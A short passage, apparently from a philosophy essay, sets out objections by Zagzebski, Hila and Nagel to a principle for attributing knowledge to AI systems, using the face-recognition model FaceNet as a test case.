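Zagzebski would still object that the model has no desire for contact with reality, and Hila would object that it does not meet the standard for rational agents. For those who restrict knowledge to living agents, the tests are irrelevant. Nagel would object that the principle demands too much, because she attributes knowledge to FaceNet, which cannot revise a verdict in light of contrary evidence. She and a defender of the principle could agree about every measurement of FaceNet and still disagree about whether it knows whose face is in a photograph.
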